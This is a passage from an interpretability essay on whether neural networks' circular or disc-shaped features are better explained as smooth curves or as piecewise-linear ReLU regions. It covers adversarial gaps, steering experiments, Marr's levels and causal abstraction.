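None of these studies reports recovering a circular or radial feature. Shafran and colleagues say that groups of neighbouring clouds capture non-linear concepts, but the neighbours' shared themes don't show that the clouds form a ring or that their order around it means anything.

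If 16 patches had evenly spaced centres on a circle, some points on the circle would be 20% of the radius away from the nearest centre. If each patch also had a local direction along the circle, the patches could form a 16-sided polygon that is never more than 1% of the radius away from the circle. A Gaussian mixture with local directions therefore needs far fewer components than a set of exemplars would to cover the circle equally closely. But it still gives only a list of patches, and someone would have to notice that they join up into a circle.

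A mixture of Gaussian clouds could in principle represent a disc with just two clouds, because the boundary between clouds of different widths is curved. For example, if two equally common round clouds in a plane have the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 3, a point 2.2 from the centre is equally likely to belong to either, and a point closer to the centre is more likely to belong to the narrower one. In BlueDot's classifier, though, the texts that mention a country form four small clusters, so training would probably put a cloud on each.

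A Voronoi cell can also approximate a disc if other centres surround its own. Exemplar partitioning would work poorly for a disc centred on the point that the method subtracts, because rescaling to unit length then maps (0.5, 0) and (2, 0) to the same point. Variation in other dimensions would preserve some of the information about distance, but Rumbelow lists the loss of magnitude as something to investigate.

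The definition of a stable region doesn't fix its shape, so a map of stable regions could show a disc directly. Janiak and colleagues mapped slices that each pass through three activations from prompts, and there was no reason to expect a disc in them. The experiments that placed activations across a plane in BlueDot's classifier and in Mistral come closer to showing one directly, but the researchers had to find the right plane before they could see the shape.

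## Whether the curve or the linear pieces are the explanation

Suppose a network recognises a roughly circular feature by adding up half-plane detectors and comparing the sum with a threshold. On one view, the network computes a polygon, and the circle is only our approximation of it. On the other, the detectors work together to measure distance from a centre, which a list of the polygon's sides leaves out. People who hold these views can agree on every weight and output and still disagree about the explanation. Their arguments concern exactness, compression, intervention and stability.

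### Exactness

The case for the linear pieces rests on the premise that an explanation of a network should be true of that network. A ReLU network is affine on every region, so its boundary is a polygon. A circle meets each side of the polygon in at most two points, so the two boundaries differ almost everywhere. So only the pieces reproduce every output, and the circle is strictly false as a description of the network.

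Requiring an explanation to be exactly true rules out too much. On a real computer, the affine pieces aren't exact either, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds each result to within about one part in 17 million. A defender of the pieces can fairly reply that this error is negligible, whereas a 16-sided polygon misses the circle by 1%. But that reply replaces the requirement of exactness with a question of how much error we can accept and where it falls.

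### Two polygons that agree on the data

Suppose two networks both approximate a disc of radius 1, one with a 16-sided polygon and the other with an octagon. Each polygon has a side perpendicular to the x-axis. Every text with the feature lies within 0.9 of the centre, and every other text lies beyond 1.1, so both networks classify all the data correctly.

The 16-sided boundary stays between 0.990 and 1.010 from the centre, and the octagonal boundary between 0.960 and 1.040. The networks' classifications differ in eight thin strips along the octagon's sides and eight small triangles at its corners, whose total area is about 5% of the disc's.

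| Point | Distance from centre | Circle | 16 sides | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.975, 0) | 0.975 | inside | inside | outside |
| (0.942, 0.390) | 1.020 | outside | outside | inside |
| (0.986, 0.196) | 1.005 | outside | inside | outside |

These differences matter for inputs unlike the ordinary data, and no test on ordinary data would reveal them. For example, a text that mentions a country only in passing might fall between the two groups, and fine-tuning might move many texts there.

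An attacker would aim for the gap between the polygon and the circle. With a circular boundary, a text must move at least 0.1 to change the network's answer. With 16 sides the minimum is 0.090, and with the octagon it is 0.060. Each minimum is the distance from the data to the circle, minus the polygon's error. We can therefore calculate how safe the network is from the circle and the error, but we need the linear pieces to find the directions in which it is weakest.

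In many dimensions the error can be far worse. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search along the spheres still found mistakes, on average 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 such random points were 1.25 apart. The boundary looked like a circle on a random slice, but on slices through the mistakes it was so warped that the network assigned some points beyond radius 2 to the inner sphere. The search found no mistakes in any of the tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, including the one in two dimensions.

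The linear pieces don't seem to cause the mistakes. The same team trained a network that squares each neuron's weighted sum instead of applying ReLU, so its boundary is a smooth ellipsoid. After a million training examples, it also made no mistakes on 20 million random points. Yet 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes were too long or too short, which puts part of one sphere on the wrong side of the boundary. The errors in axis length cancel out for a typical point.

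To support a claim that a network computes a disc or a ball, we therefore need to check its largest error as well as its accuracy. BlueDot's country disc is safer because it lies in a plane. But its detectors may also respond to the layer's other 62 dimensions, which an attacker could use.

### Compression

An explanation should be shorter than what it explains, which favours the curve. Describing a disc in a 64-dimensional layer takes 131 numbers: two vectors of 64 for the plane, two coordinates for the centre and one radius. Sixteen detectors take 1,056, since each has 64 weights, a bias and an output weight. A list of 137 affine maps on the layer takes 8,905.

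Yip and colleagues use this argument against the earlier account of the pizza network, which came from running the network on every input. They object that such a description is equal to the layer's input–output map, so it compresses nothing and gives little insight. Their integral is much shorter and has an error bound.

But a short description may not exist. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) notes that one could already call a network's matrices an algorithm. It treats a much more compact algorithm as a strong form of explainability, which most sufficiently large programs lack. Casper's transformer may be one such program, since its solvers found thresholds and cutoffs but no formula.

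A short description can also leave out important information. "A sphere of radius 1.15" is much shorter than a list of 500 axis lengths, but an attacker needs the list. Compression is a good reason to prefer the curve only after we have measured what the curve leaves out.

### Intervention

Researchers can also compare explanations by editing a network's activations, since a good explanation should predict what an edit will do. Unlike a list of affine maps, the curve suggests particular edits, such as moving a text's activations towards the centre of the disc. The runner-up in BlueDot's contest found that this edit usually changed the answer as expected.

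Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each answer, such as each day of the week, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's ordinary ones. Lower numbers are better:

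| Answers | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The model's prediction moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't adjacent along the straight line. The team also chose a path through the model's ordinary outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, those activations followed the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also finds that straight-line steering pushes a language model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along a fitted curve keeps them closer to it.

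These experiments, though, compare the curve with a straight line, not with the linear pieces. In a ReLU network the pieces predict the effect of every edit perfectly, because computing that prediction amounts to running the network. It is also unclear whether the curvature matters. If the seven days lie on a circle, a heptagon through them never comes closer to the centre than 90% of the radius, so it avoids the empty middle almost as well as the circle does. Steering along the heptagon would be a useful control. Without it, the results show that the order of the days matters, but not that the path between them has to be smooth.

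Layer 28 comes late in the model, and Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the activations by the correct answer, so the edits change the answer more than the calculation behind it. These edits are compatible with the finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama works out months by adding ordinary numbers.

### A shape that the network ignores

A shape can also be present without affecting the output. One entrant in BlueDot's contest built a new classifier for the same eight questions and reserved three of the 64 activations in layer L for a chosen shape. The shape was a sphere in one version and a tube around a helix in the other. Training pushed texts that mention a country to a small radius and other texts to a larger one. For the tube, the radius was the distance from the helix at its centre.

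The entrant then used a fixed formula to score each text by which of the two radii it was closer to, without fitting anything to the activations. The formula reached an AUC of 0.9998 for the sphere and 0.9996 for the helix. By this measure, the network stored country in the intended way.

But replacing the three activations with positions typical of the other class barely changed the output. The country score differed by 0.019 for the sphere and 0.039 for the helix between "country" and "no country" positions. A change of 0.019 would move a probability of 50% to about 50.5%. The network could produce nearly the same output without using the shape because the other 61 activations also contained information about country, with an AUC of at least 0.9996.

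After further training that rewarded the network for responding to such edits, the differences rose to 3.1 and 1.9. A change of 3.1 would raise a probability from 50% to 96%. The fixed formula still had an AUC of at least 0.994, so the readout looked nearly the same whether or not the network used the shape.

This is a serious problem for anyone who finds a circle by plotting activations and does no further tests. The linear pieces would help, because a network that doesn't use three activations should usually give them small coefficients in its local affine maps. Those coefficients are exact, and computing them for a sample of texts would be a test that takes little compute.

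### Stability

An explanation of how networks in general solve a task should still hold after retraining with a new random seed. Retraining moves the region boundaries, but the curve may stay the same. If it does, the curve is the better explanation of the general method, even if the linear pieces better describe each network.

The evidence is good for months and other cyclic concepts. Karkada and colleagues predict the shape from the text alone. If the months' tendency to occur together falls off exponentially with the time between them, the n-th harmonic of the layout has a size proportional to

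1/√(1 + (πnσ)²),

where σ measures how slowly the tendency falls. The first harmonic makes the circle. Simple word embeddings form it too, and the models that produce them have no ReLU neurons, so the circle can't depend on where neurons switch.

However, only a layout recurs here, and the same layout can serve different computations or none. The modular addition networks are better evidence because many of them share both the circles and the phase doubling that uses them. Even in those networks, the input weights can be cosines or square waves, so the curve that reappears after retraining is the one the neurons produce together.

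BlueDot's disc does poorly on this test. The contest entrant trained the new classifiers on the eight questions alone, confining three activations to the shape but not controlling where each text fell on it. A linear probe could then identify the country with an AUC of at least 0.9996. So retraining probably changes the disc along with the pieces. The disc may explain how BlueDot's network recognises countries, but it doesn't explain how classifiers usually do.

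### Marr's levels

The disagreement partly disappears if the curve and the pieces answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying any system that processes information, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to AI. For a disc reader, the levels would be:

| Level | What it describes | The disc reader |
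|---|---|---|
| Computational | the problem and its ideal solution | decide whether a text mentions a country |
| Algorithmic | the representations and steps that approximate the solution | measure distance from a centre and compare it with a threshold |
| Implementation | how the system carries out those steps | add the outputs of 16 ReLU neurons with particular weights |

Ku and colleagues argue that an ideal solution can help explain a system that only approximates it, because the deviations show what has to be explained at other levels. For example, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. The rules of counting don't explain this difference, which Ku and colleagues attribute to 30 being more common in text. The corners of a polygon are a similar deviation, and the neurons' directions explain them.

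The levels don't determine which algorithm belongs in the middle row, though. "Add 16 rectified numbers and compare the sum with a threshold" also describes an algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially, with the activations as the representations and running the network as the algorithm. To apply them less trivially, we need a way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm.

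### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal version of that test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it to define when an understandable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network, and allows for degrees of faithfulness. The test needs a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's. We edit the network, run it and translate the result, then make the matching edit in the algorithm and run that. If the results agree for all the permitted edits, the network implements the algorithm.

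*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small ReLU network that includes the neurons max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their outputs are equal only when x₁ = x₂. The translation can therefore replace the two outputs with a single yes/no variable, "same", which appears in neither neuron alone. Distance from a centre is a similar variable, made from 16 neurons instead of two.

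Geiger and colleagues also discuss a case very similar to the circle and the polygon, in which a network follows a simple algorithm except on one input. Strictly speaking, the network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception, since that one matches it perfectly. But they suggest that the simple algorithm may explain more, because it may predict better on new inputs and it allows us to say that the network made a mistake. For example, the octagon network can classify a text at distance 1.02 as inside. This is an error if the network is measuring distance, and we can ask what caused it, but it is not an error if the polygon is the whole explanation.

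They give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can misrepresent the thing. The sphere and the helix met the first condition before the extra training but barely met the second.

The main objection is that the match between network and algorithm can come from the translation rather than the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted translations, almost any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input, which a ReLU layer can violate by mapping a whole region to one point. But their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. With a flexible learned translation, language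 models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm that identifies who received something in a sentence. Two small trained models that had never learned the task also matched the algorithm, though less accurately.

Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but a disc needs a non-linear one. The plane is a linear part of the layer, but distance from the centre is not a linear function of position in it. In BlueDot's plane, this distance encodes country and direction encodes food and sentiment, so changing only the country means changing the distance and keeping the angle. This requires translating positions into polar coordinates. The translation is a fixed formula that needs only a plane and a centre, so it has far less freedom than the networks Sutter and colleagues trained. The natural safeguard is to fix the translation on some texts and test the edits on others.

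### Directions as the natural unit

A third answer is that the right unit is a direction, rather than a curve or a linear piece. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer's architecture favours directions, because attention moves information between words with linear maps and the output layer scores the next word with another. If such a map reads out a feature, some weighted sum w·h of the activations h must give the feature's value in every context. The activations in two contexts with the same value can then differ only at right angles to w. For a yes/no feature, the relevant information therefore lies along a single direction.

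Directions work well for many features. With the best attention head in Llama 3 8B, the directions of five country names were enough to match descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" with the right country 83% of the time.

But the theorem assumes that a weighted sum can read the feature, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. It doesn't show that every feature a network uses meets this condition. Saurez and colleagues found a counterexample when they trained a transformer to divide modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small non-linear network. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, and the numbers didn't form a circle. In some other runs, a circle did form and the linear probe succeeded.

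In BlueDot's classifier, layer L feeds into a ReLU layer, so country doesn't need a direction at layer L. Country must have a direction just before the output layer, because that layer is linear. Directions describe the result of the ReLU step well, but they don't explain how the step turns a distance into a direction. The curve and the linear pieces are rival explanations of that conversion.

### The curve with its error and its pieces

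I think the best explanation combines the curve and the linear pieces. For the 16-sided network, a full explanation would be that it measures distance from a centre in a particular plane and accepts anything closer than 1. Its boundary, which 16 named neurons produce, is within 1% of the circle of radius 1, with the largest errors at the corners and the middles of the sides. Moving activations toward or away from the centre changes the network's answer at the circle, to within that error.

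Each part of this combination can be shown to be wrong, which is an advantage over a circle on a plot. But if the allowed error is large enough, almost any shape fits. For example, four detectors give a square that misses the best circle by 17%. "Square" is a better description than "circle" here because it is just as short and has no error. A proposed curve should therefore have to fit better than other shapes that take about as many numbers to describe. For BlueDot's feature, those shapes would include an ellipse and a slab.

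The error also depends on how we measure it. An average over ordinary inputs would have made the 500-dimensional networks look perfect. A worst-case bound is safer, but hard to obtain and possibly loose. The integration bounds for modular addition were about ten times larger than the measured errors. Nobody seems to have derived any bound for BlueDot's disc, so the explanation of that disc is still incomplete.

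Adding the pieces also makes the explanation less compressed. If we list every region, the combined explanation is longer than the list alone. It stays short only if a few neurons account for most of the error, which we would have to check for each feature. In a network like Casper's transformer, where nobody has found a curve that the network uses, the combined explanation is just a list of cutoffs.
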